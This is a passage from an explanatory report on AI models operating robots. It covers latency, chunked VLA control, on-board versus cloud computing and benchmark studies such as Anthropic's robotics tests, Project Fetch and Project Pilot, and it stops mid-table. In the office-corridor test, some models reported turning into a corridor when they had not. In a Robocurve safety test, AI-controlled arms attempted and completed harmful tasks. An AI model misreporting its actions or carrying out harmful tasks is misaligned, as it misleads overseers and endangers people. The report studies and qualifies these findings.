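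Images and reasoning make the delay longer. In the study's logs, a text-only turn usually took 2 to 8 seconds, and a turn with one or two images took 5 to 15. With a high reasoning setting, two of the Claude models typically needed 15 to 60 seconds and occasionally up to three minutes. These are rough figures from shared servers, and Berman and colleagues did not run a formal latency test. They paused the simulator while a model worked out its next command to a legged robot, because otherwise every model would have failed just from being too slow.

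### What action chunks hide

VLAs are much faster than general language models, but most still cannot finish a computation in the time between commands, which is 20 milliseconds at 50 Hz. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls meeting this deadline practically unattainable for a robot that waits for each result. Robots therefore carry out one action chunk while the network computes the next, which engineers call asynchronous execution.

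The delay then makes some of the robot's movements out of date. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) measures the delay in control steps, by dividing the computing time by the length of one step. In *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026), for example, the network needed about 170 milliseconds, or about six steps, but the researchers fixed the delay at eight steps (267 milliseconds) for consistency. By the time a new chunk arrived, the robot had already carried out eight movements from the old chunk in place of the new chunk's first eight.

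Longer chunks hide more delay, but by the end of one of π0's chunks the robot is acting on a view at least a second old. In the balance example, a lean too small to notice when the chunk began would be more than eleven times larger by the end. Chunks can therefore help an arm reach for a watering can, but a long chunk cannot keep a robot upright. The joins between chunks are another weakness, because the hand jerks if the old chunk was taking it to the left of the can's handle and the new one takes it to the right.

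Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, measured how much delay a robot can tolerate when its model computes actions in chunks. They ran Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on a pair of inexpensive arms that had to pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box. The robot carried out 20 actions from each chunk of 50. With an A100, a data-centre processor, the model computed a chunk in about 60 milliseconds, and the arms succeeded in 80% of 20 attempts. With a Jetson Thor, a computer made for robots, a chunk took 144 milliseconds and the success rate was the same. With the older Jetson Orin, a chunk took 440 milliseconds and the success rate fell to 30%, because the arms ran out of movements before the next chunk was ready and kept stopping and starting. Most failures came when the arms picked up the tape or handed it over, where an error of a few centimetres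 is enough to drop it.

So extra delay did no harm until the robot ran out of planned movements, and then it did a lot of harm. Three computers and one task are not much evidence for a general rule, but the mechanism is simple and probably applies to other robots that plan movements in chunks.

### The limits of an on-board computer

A robot's computer must first be fast enough. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) rules out chips that are too slow for a given model, and compares cost and energy only among the rest.

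Speed often depends less on how fast the chip calculates than on its memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can read numbers from memory. To write one token, a network uses nearly all its weights, and the chip has to read them again for every token. This gives a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights.

The Jetson AGX Thor reads 273 gigabytes a second. VLA-0, an open model that writes its movements as text, has 3.75 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 7.5 gigabytes. Hence

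273 / 7.5 ≈ 36 tokens per second.

*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed this model on a Thor. The model generated 208 tokens in about 6.3 seconds, or 33 a second, which is close to the ceiling. Those tokens describe eight movements, but in the model's standard test the robot carries out only one before the model starts again.

Flow matching avoids most of this cost. The action expert in π0 has 300 million parameters, or 0.6 gigabytes, and the chip reads them once for each of the ten correction steps:

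10 × 0.6 / 273 ≈ 0.022 seconds.

That is 22 milliseconds for 50 movements. A more detailed calculation in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) gives 26 milliseconds for this stage on a Thor and 53 milliseconds for the whole model, including image processing.

Xu and colleagues timed 18 open VLAs on the Thor and found delays from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. Parameter count explained at most 15% of the variation. The delay mostly followed the number of steps a model takes to generate its movements. One model can generate actions in two ways, so there were 19 configurations, and only 10 could keep up with a simulated robot that needs 20 commands a second.

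Better software can also help a lot. Xu and colleagues cut π0.5's time from 318 to 44 milliseconds by compiling the model, running it with specialised software and storing most weights in four bits. But only two of the 18 models had such software. Compiling π0.5 also altered its movements slightly and could flip a command to the gripper. Older hardware leaves less room for improvement. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) estimated that the Orin could hardly run models like π0.5 at 10 Hz, even on fairly optimistic assumptions.

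Memory size is a separate limit. A mobile robot needs several models at once, and Pohland and colleagues found that mapping, planning, navigation and arm control together took about 50 gigabytes, while their Orin had 32. NVIDIA's DreamZero needed more than 120 gigabytes by itself. Each computation took 19 seconds on the Thor, whereas DreamZero's developers reached 7 Hz with data-centre processors.

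Power is probably the limit that owners notice first. The Stretch 3, a household robot in the same study, has a battery of 216 watt-hours, and its motors and sensors draw about 30 watts. If it carries only a small 6-watt computer to pass data to a server, it can run for

216 / (30 + 6) = 6 hours.

With an on-board computer that draws 60 watts, well within the Thor's range of 40 to 130, it runs for

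216 / (30 + 60) = 2.4 hours.

The robot also has to get rid of those 60 watts as heat. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) add that a heavier computer can make a robot less stable, and that a factory would have to buy one for every robot.

Flying robots have the tightest limits. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a flight controller for a Jetson Orin Nano, which has 8 gigabytes of memory and runs at 15 watts in this design. The finished controller takes up 73 megabytes. The chip could read all of it from memory in about a millisecond, but the developers have not yet timed it on the device.

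### Gemini Robotics On-Device 2

Some robots have to work without a dependable network. Google DeepMind made a VLA for them called *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*. Its product page gives network latency and missing internet connections as the reasons for running it locally. Its model card (2026) describes it as a combination of Gemini Robotics 1.5 technology and Gemma, Google's family of smaller models.

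Its main advance over the first version is learning to control new robots faster. On the SO101, an inexpensive arm that neither version had encountered before the last stage of training, its success rate was 53.3%, compared with 6.7% for the old version. On a Dexmate robot, the rates were 75.6% and 33.3%. Google DeepMind says the model needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new robot. These are the company's own tests, and only selected testers can use the model.

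The model's smaller size seems to narrow the range of tasks and robots it handles well. Google DeepMind says it is competitive with larger models on tasks similar to those in its training, but limited on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints. The company gives no parameter count, speed or hardware requirement, so the model can't be compared with the Thor measurements above.

Google DeepMind recommends pairing this on-board VLA with a higher-level embodied reasoning model that can judge whether an instruction is safe, and with lower-level controllers for balance, force and avoiding collisions. The reasoning model can be slow and remote, but the balance controller has to be fast.

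### Borrowing a faster computer

Cloud robotics means moving part of a robot's computing or memory to remote machines. The argument for it is that a fast enough remote processor saves more time than the network adds. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a B100, a data-centre processor, could run π0 in 3 milliseconds. A 5G connection to a nearby server brings the total to 28 milliseconds, compared with the 53 they calculated for the Thor. The on-board computer was faster only when the mobile connection was slow or the data centre was distant.

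The table compares these calculations with measurements of the closely related π0.5. The calculated times assume nearly ideal software. When Jiang and colleagues checked their method against a real system, the system reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed.

| Computer | Network | Time per chunk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin | none, on-board | 440 ms | measured, Pohland and colleagues |
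| Jetson Thor | none, on-board | 144 ms | measured, Pohland and colleagues |
| Jetson Thor, specialised software, chunks of 10 | none, on-board | 44 ms | measured, Xu and colleagues |
| A100 | not included | 60 ms | measured, Pohland and colleagues |
| B100 | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms | calculated, Jiang and colleagues |
| B100 | 5G | 28 ms | calculated, Jiang and colleagues |
| B100 | 4G and a distant data centre | 273 ms | calculated, Jiang and colleagues |

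A server in the same building is the most promising arrangement for factories. Adamopoulos and colleagues measured delays as short as about a third of those on a Thor, including the time on Wi-Fi 7. Robots can also share the server, because each spends most of its time carrying out a chunk and only occasionally needs another. In their largest experiment, a server with four processors met the deadline for 98% of requests from up to 64 robots.

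Network bandwidth and delay can also limit what runs in a data centre. For the tape task, Pohland and colleagues had to send about 100 megabits a second of uncompressed video from three cameras, more than the 80 megabits a second that Jiang and colleagues assume for a 5G upload. Compressing the video reduced the success rate. Adding a network delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way also reduced it, from 80% to 70% on a desktop-sized server. If that test also used 20 attempts, the difference is only two attempts and could easily be chance.

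Jiang and colleagues found that splitting a VLA between the robot and a server was slower than running the whole model on the server. In their version, the action expert on the robot has to wait for the large network's intermediate results, which take 44 milliseconds to arrive over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 milliseconds over 5G.

Other designs avoid this problem by never making the robot wait. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), the cloud model plans from an old image, while a small network on the robot combines the latest plan it has with the current view. Training includes random delays, so the small network learns how much to rely on an old plan. Figure trained Helix in a similar way.

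*AsyncShield* (2026) applies the idea to robots that drive, and uses geometry to correct the old command. Suppose the cloud model uses an image to send the robot to a point 2 m ahead, but the robot moves half a metre forward before the command arrives. Software on the robot changes the target to 1.5 m ahead. It then weighs that target against laser scanner readings, so the robot can still avoid somebody who has just stepped in front of it.

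### Work that can be done in advance

Much of the computing, most clearly training, doesn't have to happen while the robot moves. Training can take weeks in a data centre and still produce a controller that runs in milliseconds. In one part of the Anthropic study, language models designed training runs for simulated legged robots, with a limit of four hours and 200,000 parameters. At two bytes per parameter, such a controller occupies at most 0.4 megabytes, and even a small on-board chip could run it far more than 83 times a second.

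Writing control code works the same way. A language model can spend a minute writing a program that then runs without it. Berman and colleagues found that several models could write a Python controller that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, although the same models were hundreds of times too slow to send the commands themselves.

Planning also tolerates delay. Pohland and colleagues found that a robot took an average of 312 seconds with the A100, and 360 with the Thor, to check whether a laboratory door was open. That difference would rarely be a reason to choose one computer over the other. A remote computer can use the time to rehearse the plan in a simulator, much as Moravec wanted his third-generation robots to do. It might try a hundred versions of the watering-can errand, with the can fuller or further to the left, and send the robot the plan that fails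 least often. The sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when something learned in a simulator is used in the physical world, limits how reliable the result is. The room may also have changed in the meantime, so the robot still has to check the plan against what its cameras show.

Remote computers can also pool the experience of many robots, which is often called fleet learning. Each robot uploads recordings of its work, a data centre trains one model on all of them, and every robot receives the update. If one robot learns that a cupboard door sticks, the others don't have to discover it themselves. The 13 robots behind RT-2 did this on a small scale. A thousand working robots would match Helix's 500 hours of recordings in half an hour.

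But most of those hours would be repetitive, and a recording of a failure is useful only if somebody or something labels it as one. Uploading every recording would also be difficult. At the tape task's 100 megabits a second, one robot would generate 360 gigabytes in an eight-hour day, so the robots would have to select what to send. Because they would share a model, a bad update could also affect every robot at once.

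Finally, a data centre can compress a large model into a small one, which is called distillation. Engineers run the large model on many recorded situations, store the movements it outputs, and train a much smaller network to produce the same movements. If the small network has a tenth of the weights, the bandwidth formula allows it to run up to ten times as fast. It can be smaller because it needs only part of the large model's knowledge; a controller for watering plants doesn't need to recognise celebrities, for example. But the small network can't be relied on in situations that the recordings left out, which is when a robot would most need the large model's broader knowledge.

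### Whether the division will last

Some researchers expect faster computers and networks to make it unimportant where a robot's intelligence runs. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) expects general models in the cloud to operate robots as they now operate software. A factory arm or a car with an internet connection could then gain new abilities without new sensors or processors. He accepts that latency and reliability are problems today, but suspects engineers can overcome them.

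Recent progress gives this view some support. According to Jiang and colleagues, a B100 could run a hypothetical VLA with 81 billion parameters, about thirty times the size of π0, at almost 10 Hz. Software is improving too. On a set of simulated tasks, *FlashVLA* (2026) took 22.1 milliseconds per step, compared with 53.8 for π0.5, and had a slightly higher success rate. General language models are much slower, and would need about eight years to reach 83 Hz if their response time halved every year.

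The opposing view is that physics and reliability will keep part of the work on the robot. Physics is the weaker reason, because the speed of light does not rule out balancing a robot from another city. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal to a data centre 1,000 km away and back takes at least 10 milliseconds. That is most of the 12 milliseconds between commands at 83 Hz, but a body with a time constant of 320 milliseconds hardly moves in 10 milliseconds, and a controller can allow for a constant delay.

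Reliability is harder to deal with, because one long delay can make a robot fall even if the average delay is short. In the balance example, the robot could recover if the connection dropped for half a second, but not if it dropped for two seconds. Pohland and colleagues saw a similar effect without a network when they had a wheeled robot turn a corner and avoid a hidden obstacle. With the small Orin Nano computer, the robot's map updated about as quickly on average as with larger computers, but some updates took up to half a second. The robot avoided the obstacle in 70% of attempts, compared with 100% with the larger computers.

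Moving the fastest controllers off the robot would also achieve little. They are small and use little power, so running them remotely would save almost nothing, and a network fault could make the robot fall. Isola's forecast doesn't require the move either. If robots need no modification, they keep their existing controllers, and the cloud model only sends commands to them. VLAs are more likely to move, since they are large enough to drain a battery but can tolerate a short delay. A factory with good Wi-Fi has reason to run them on a shared server, while a robot that works in fields or basements will probably have to carry its own.

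## Can a general language model operate a robot it was not trained for?

General language models can operate some unfamiliar robots if other software handles most of the movement. Models released in 2026 can steer a robot dog to a target or fly part of a drone mission. They still fail at most jobs that need a precise grip or a long sequence of correct steps.

Google researchers released SayCan in April 2022, before ChatGPT came out. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, SayCan used a language model to break a request such as cleaning up a spill into small steps, beginning with getting a rag. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports that SayCan's planning accuracy was 84%, but that it needed a trained controller for every skill. Researchers have since removed some of that help to test how much the language model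 can do by itself.

### Anthropic's test of twelve models

The broadest of these tests is *Claude plays robotics*, the July 2026 study that used models' response times to explain why they can't balance a robot in real time. Berman and colleagues tested six Claude models, from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, and six models from OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba. The bodies included a simulated robot arm, a simulated humanoid, simulated toy systems such as a pole to balance, and a four-legged Unitree Go2, which the team used both in simulation and in an office.

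The models controlled these bodies in four ways. For the four-legged robot, they worked like this:

- In direct control, the model reads the robot's state and chooses the commands for its 12 joints, one step at a time.
- In programmatic control, the model writes a Python function that turns readings into joint commands.
- In reinforcement learning, the model designs the training run for a small controller, including the score that rewards good movement.
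- In policy control, the robot already has a walking controller, and the model only tells it how fast to move forwards, sideways or around.

Most combinations of a model and a test got 35 trials, but the arm tests got 200 and the navigation tests 100. For the toys and legged robots, the team paused the simulator between commands, so the results under direct control show what the models might do if they were much faster. The arm's simulator kept running.

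The models' combined scores, which exclude the navigation tests, ranged from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. The score averages very different tasks, so it is more useful for ranking the models than for judging what any of them can do.

No model got the humanoid up from the floor. The four-legged robot was easier. Opus 4.6 could keep it balanced by direct control but could not make it stand up, and failed even with more help in trials that started with the robot on its back. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote balancing programs about as good as those of the best Claude models, but did far worse when they had to control the motors directly. A model can evidently write a rule for balancing without being able to apply it step by step.

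The arm had to do kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, taken from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but no coordinates for the plate or the stove. It returned seven numbers describing the gripper's next motion. The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks, and the best, Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 trials. But newer models got further before failing. For example, Opus 4.6 reached and grasped the right object much more often than Opus 4.

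A separate research team found the same dependence on the form of control. In its benchmark, *CaP-Bench*, models including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs for robot arms, with tasks ranging from lifting a cube to coordinating two arms. Even the strongest models failed at most tasks when they had to work without ready-made high-level functions, as The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports. The tasks and programming tools differed, so this isn't an exact replication, but the result makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a quirk of Anthropic's set-up.

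### What a compass and a pointer changed

With a walking controller in place, the models only had to handle navigation. Berman and colleagues tested them on eleven navigation tasks in simulation, such as finding a red ball behind obstacles, getting through a maze, and returning to the start from memory after the route markers had vanished. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 at its best setting, and Opus 4.6 scored about 40. Progress between versions was uneven. Opus 4.7 was much better than Opus 4.6 at detecting that a turn had stopped short, but it scored only 3% on a course with invisible walls, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

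The researchers then tried giving the models extra information. Neither a crosshair drawn on the camera image nor a coloured overlay showing distances made much difference. Adding the robot's compass heading in degrees to each message raised the score of every model tested. For the arm, the most useful aid was a small red cross that the model could move around the gripper's camera image to find out what object was at that point and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% (3 of 50 trials) to 32% (16 of 50).

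Both aids give the model a measurement it would otherwise have to estimate from a picture. The pointer's effect suggests that Mythos Preview often had a workable plan for the plate and the stove but misjudged where they were. Even with the pointer, it failed two-thirds of the time, so position was not its only problem. The image marks that improved GR00T 2's short moves also suggest trouble judging positions, although GR00T 2 is a controller rather than a reasoner.

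Extra reasoning was less useful. On the toy tasks, newer models did worse with a larger reasoning budget, perhaps because they over-engineered simple problems. A larger budget made no major difference to the Claude models' work with the arm. But GPT-5.4 improved at controlling legged robots, and Mythos Preview's navigation score rose from 40 at its low reasoning setting to 54 at its maximum. For most models, though, thinking longer did not make up for a wrong idea of where the robot was.

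The models also made little use of long-term memory. Berman and colleagues cut the history of each attempt with the arm to the first 10 turns and the last 6 or 12, and only Opus 4.6's results fell by a statistically significant amount. The other models seem to have relied mainly on the last few steps, which is enough to correct a grip but not to remember a route.

There were too few runs with the physical Go2 to give success rates, but the failures were similar. In one task, the robot had to walk up to an overturned table that started about 25 feet (7.6 metres) behind it. Many models stopped too early. Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model that was not among the twelve, steered towards the table's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped the robot. No model completed a loop of the office corridors using only the camera. Some missed the opening to the next corridor, and others reported turning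 into it when they hadn't. In another run, the robot walked into a bin.

### Supervising a trained controller

A language model can also work with a VLA. Berman and colleagues paired the models with MolmoAct, an open VLA that performs well on the LIBERO tasks. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it.

On the 40 standard tasks, having a language model supervise MolmoAct worked far better than having it drive the arm alone, but every pair did worse than MolmoAct without a supervisor. Berman and colleagues write in their summary that the best supervisors close most of the gap, but in the detailed results they describe every model as substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. The second, more cautious description seems right. The most capable model, Mythos Preview, did worse as a supervisor than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode good proposals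 too often.

A small rate of needless corrections can do a lot of damage. Suppose a task takes 100 movements, all of MolmoAct's proposals are good, and the supervisor wrongly replaces 2% of them. The chance of getting through the task without a wrong replacement is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

MolmoAct could recover from some of these errors, so the real loss would be smaller. But a supervisor still has to be right very often to improve a controller that already works.

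Supervision by a language model is more useful when the controller is bad. On three new tasks made from familiar LIBERO scenes, MolmoAct failed every baseline trial. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 sometimes succeeded when supervising it, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. Any success is an improvement on zero, and each model had only 36 trials, so the test shows that supervision can help but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

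Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 followed most of MolmoAct's proposals on familiar tasks but far fewer on the new ones. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 followed them at about the same rate on both kinds of task, which suggests that they weren't distinguishing good proposals from bad ones.

NVIDIA's reasoner, by contrast, improved GR00T 2 even on assembly tasks that GR00T 2 could often do alone, perhaps because it left the individual movements to the controller. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same robot, so this explanation is tentative.

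### Project Fetch

Connecting a computer to an unfamiliar robot can take longer than programming the robot to do something. In August 2025, Anthropic tested how much a language model helps with this work (*Project Fetch*, 2025). The company randomly divided eight employees, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams that had to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude Opus 4.1. The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's handset. Then they connected their own computers to its camera and lidar (a laser distance sensor) and wrote a program to steer it. Finally, they tried to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

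The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its largest advantage was in connecting to the robot. False information online led the other team to reject the easiest method, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. But the other team was quicker at writing a steering program and at tracking the robot's position, partly because the team with Claude tried several approaches at once. With only two teams and one day of work, differences between the people could explain some of the results.

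*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes the follow-up experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The model did the work three times.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
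| The same four, plus detecting the ball | not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was thus about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude on the four shared tasks. Before the first experiment, Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.1 could do the job alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie and colleagues attribute the change to general improvements in the models, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve their robotics skills.

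The speed-up applies to writing software, because the robot dog could already walk. Opus 4.7's program still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it controlled the pushes poorly. People using the handset controlled them by watching the ball drift and adjusting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it.

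### Project Pilot

A flying robot gives a program less room for error. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, models had to write software to make a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, divided the mission into five parts and simulated each one in a benchmark called Drone-Bench. The software had to build a map from videos of the office, locate the drone on the map, fly between rooms, detect the person from a photograph, and follow them. For comparison, Andon Labs' staff wrote their own programs with the help of coding agents.

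Andon Labs tested 15 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and Fable 5 did best. In its best runs, it matched or beat the comparison programs on every part except building the map, where it reached about 47% of their performance. On average over ten runs, it matched them on only three of the five parts.

On a physical drone, Fable 5's software followed a person more closely than Andon Labs' program did. But it couldn't get from room to room, and it flew the drone into a wall it had identified as a doorway. Errors in the map had carried over into locating the drone and planning its path. A system can therefore succeed at four of a mission's five parts and still fail the mission. For the same reason, better map-building alone could make the whole mission possible quite suddenly. The tests used slow flights in a single office with few people, so they provide little evidence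 about flying through a crowd outdoors.

The models wrote programs in advance because steering the drone step by step had gone badly. In the discussion *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, Andon Labs explained that commands such as "go forward 3m" made the drone too slow to follow anyone, and that models were also bad at choosing them. Direct steering went better in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, where small open models navigated well but often broke the rules for issuing commands or failed to end the task properly. The models that stopped short of the overturned table also had trouble deciding when they had finished.

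### Isola's robot-use agents

In *Robot-Use Agents* (September 2026), Isola forecast that cloud models would operate ordinary robots. This forecast is more plausible if a model can learn to use an unfamiliar robot in ten minutes.

Isola starts from the fact that language models already use calculators, search engines and whole computers as tools. A robot can become another tool if its maker releases a software update that lets an outside program read its sensors and command its motors. The model would then work out how to use it. Today, giving robots new intelligence takes a separate engineering project for each type of body. If Isola is right, every connected robot could benefit as soon as the cloud model improves. Language models still control robots far less well than dedicated systems do, and he doesn't claim that robots run this way would be the best. His forecast is about how quickly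 a moderate level of ability could spread.

Project Fetch supports this argument's claim about connection, since Opus 4.7 quickly worked out how to use a commercial robot's interface. But the Anthropic study suggests a limit, because the models relied on a robot dog's good walking controller to steer it and had no comparable skill of their own to replace it. An update that gives models access to a robot's motors would be much less useful than one that gives them access to a controller for walking or grasping. Robots with good controllers are therefore likely to benefit first.

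Isola argues that the limits are becoming less restrictive with newer models, particularly Fable and GPT-6 Astra. He cites the Anthropic study and demonstrations by two companies, Robocurve and Waddle Labs. Demonstrations can leave out failures, so the later benchmark results are more informative.

### Tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successors

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days, an OpenAI robotics employee had connected it to a cheap arm and some brushes, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Understanding Robots, Astra specifies the exact positions the gripper should move to, whereas earlier language models mostly gave instructions to a robot model. Astra also pauses for seconds between movements. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, said its abilities had shocked people but called it "not very useful"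 at present. OpenAI has robotics staff, so Astra's training may have included robot data. If it did, Astra is a less clear example than Opus 4.7 of a model operating a robot without being trained to do so.

Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with tasks that required precision, such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialised models showed the reverse pattern. Astra's average score therefore depended on the mix of tasks, and a few more that required precision could have put another model first.

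Physical tests give some support to the claim that general models can outperform robot models. Robocurve's founders say that Claude Fable 5 sometimes outperformed the open VLA MolmoAct2 at simple tasks with a pair of arms, though their source is a page promoting the company, Y Combinator's *Robocurve*. Robocurve later published full records of a safety test with physical arms. In that test, Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports, Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and MolmoAct2 completed 6 of 71. But MolmoAct2 is a weak baseline. It had completed none of 100 trials in an earlier Robocurve test, and a VLA adapted to these arms and tasks might have done much better.

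The control software still matters with the newer models. In an experiment described in Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with physical arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let the same model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of 4 minutes, and the average computing cost fell from $164.34 to $12.72.

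Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, created the benchmark in the article's title. In November 2026 it had nine models write code for a simulated Unitree G1, the humanoid that no model in the Anthropic study could get to stand, but this time a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks before the scored attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts and scored 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. The original GPT-6 Astra, less than three months old, scored 46.1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, up from 29.1 for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

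All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. Using the hands was much harder. No model put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. In every successful attempt at putting a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it. This made up for the lack of a good grasping controller, but it would not work for a shirt.

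Two other benchmarks tested longer jobs. In LADDER, from NVIDIA and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, the leading models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* reports that even the best succeeded only about a third of the time on tasks of eight to ten actions. That is consistent with fairly good performance on each action. If the actions succeed independently with probability p, and there are nine of them, then

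p⁹ = 1/3, so p ≈ 0.89.

One of the leading robot models could move a single object but almost never completed five or more actions in a row. General models therefore already had an advantage on long tasks, though some cost more than $6 per success.

The first results of Robots' Last Exam, published on 28 November 2026, show how much harder a job becomes when a model has to control a robot's body. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* describes 16 simulated jobs based on real occupations, such as preparing a drink in a café. Using grippers that floated freely in space, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the jobs, Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. None of the nine models completed any with a simulated two-armed robot that had the usual limits on its movement. Fable 5.2 did better on short, separate tasks with everything already in position, completing 46 of 80.

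### Li's and LeCun's objections

Besides slowness, Isola names two objections to using language models to operate robots. According to Isola, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on vision, thinks the models have poor spatial intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that they don't understand causes and physics well enough. Each objection can mean that today's models are weak in this respect, or that models of this type will stay weak. The robot tests are better evidence about today's models than about whether the weakness will last.

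The tests largely support Li's view of spatial ability for the models of mid-2026. A compass helped every model, which it would not have done if they had kept track of their heading, and Fable 5 could not do the map-building part of Drone-Bench. But the weakness is shrinking. Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with written descriptions from Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests they got little precise information from images. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, so they were getting something from the images that the descriptions left out. Fable 5 worked out the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees by writing a program that traced the lines between floor tiles to their vanishing point. This may be a different ability from judging space at a glance, but a robot could use either.

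The evidence that models understand causes and physics is more mixed. A model that understands how a system will respond should do fairly well on its first attempt. In the toy tasks, first attempts hardly improved from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, and most of the progress came from adjusting after failures. Mythos Preview was a partial exception, with better first attempts at balancing a pole. The models also struggled to plan a whole walk from a map before the robot moved. Practice runs helped on an easy L-shaped corridor, but on a longer course Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 failed every trial even after 20 practice runs. They had apparently learned one sequence of commands but not how to predict the result of a new one.

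On the other side, Berman and colleagues invented a pinball game, TwinFlipper, that no model could have seen in its training data. The player has to keep the ball in the air by bouncing it gently with two flippers. Newer Claude models wrote better programs for it than older ones, and GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent controller. They probably needed some usable knowledge of how a ball bounces to do this, even if they found the details by trial and error.

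Failures with real or simulated objects are harder to interpret. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told its nine models that a dish was fragile, and seven of them broke it at least once. They may have failed to predict what a hard grip or a drop would do, or predicted it correctly but lacked the control to prevent it. To separate these explanations, a test would have to make the model predict the effect of a movement before the robot makes it, and score the prediction separately from the result. If the model predicts that the dish will slip, it needs better control of the hand, but if it predicts that the dish will stay put, it has the problem LeCun describes.

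## What does each side gain or lose when language and movement are trained in one model?

Operating the robot dog didn't change Claude Opus 4.7's weights, so it couldn't change how well the model reasons. Training one model on both language and movement does change the weights. Controllers generally benefit from starting out as language models, but a language model tends to lose abilities when it becomes a controller, sometimes to the point where it can't answer a yes-or-no question about a picture.

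### What a controller gains from language

Google DeepMind's RT-2 gave the best-known early evidence of the gain. In 2023 Brohan and colleagues compared it with RT-1, an earlier controller trained on the same kitchen demonstrations but not built on a vision-language model (VLM). Both did about equally well on familiar tasks. With objects, backgrounds and rooms missing from the robot data, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%. RT-1 was also much smaller, so this comparison alone doesn't show that web knowledge made the difference. But size was not the explanation, because an RT-2 network that the team trained from scratch on only robot data did very poorly.

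It would be natural to expect that a better VLM makes a better controller. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested this by turning nine open VLMs into controllers with the same recipe. They added fewer than 1% new weights, gave every model a single small camera image, and trained all the weights on the same robot data. They then ran the controllers on three simulated benchmarks. Calvin asks for five tasks in a row and counts how many the robot completes, while Simpler and Libero-Long measure success rates. Five of the nine models show the pattern:

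| VLM | Parameters as a controller | Calvin (out of 5) | Simpler | Libero-Long |
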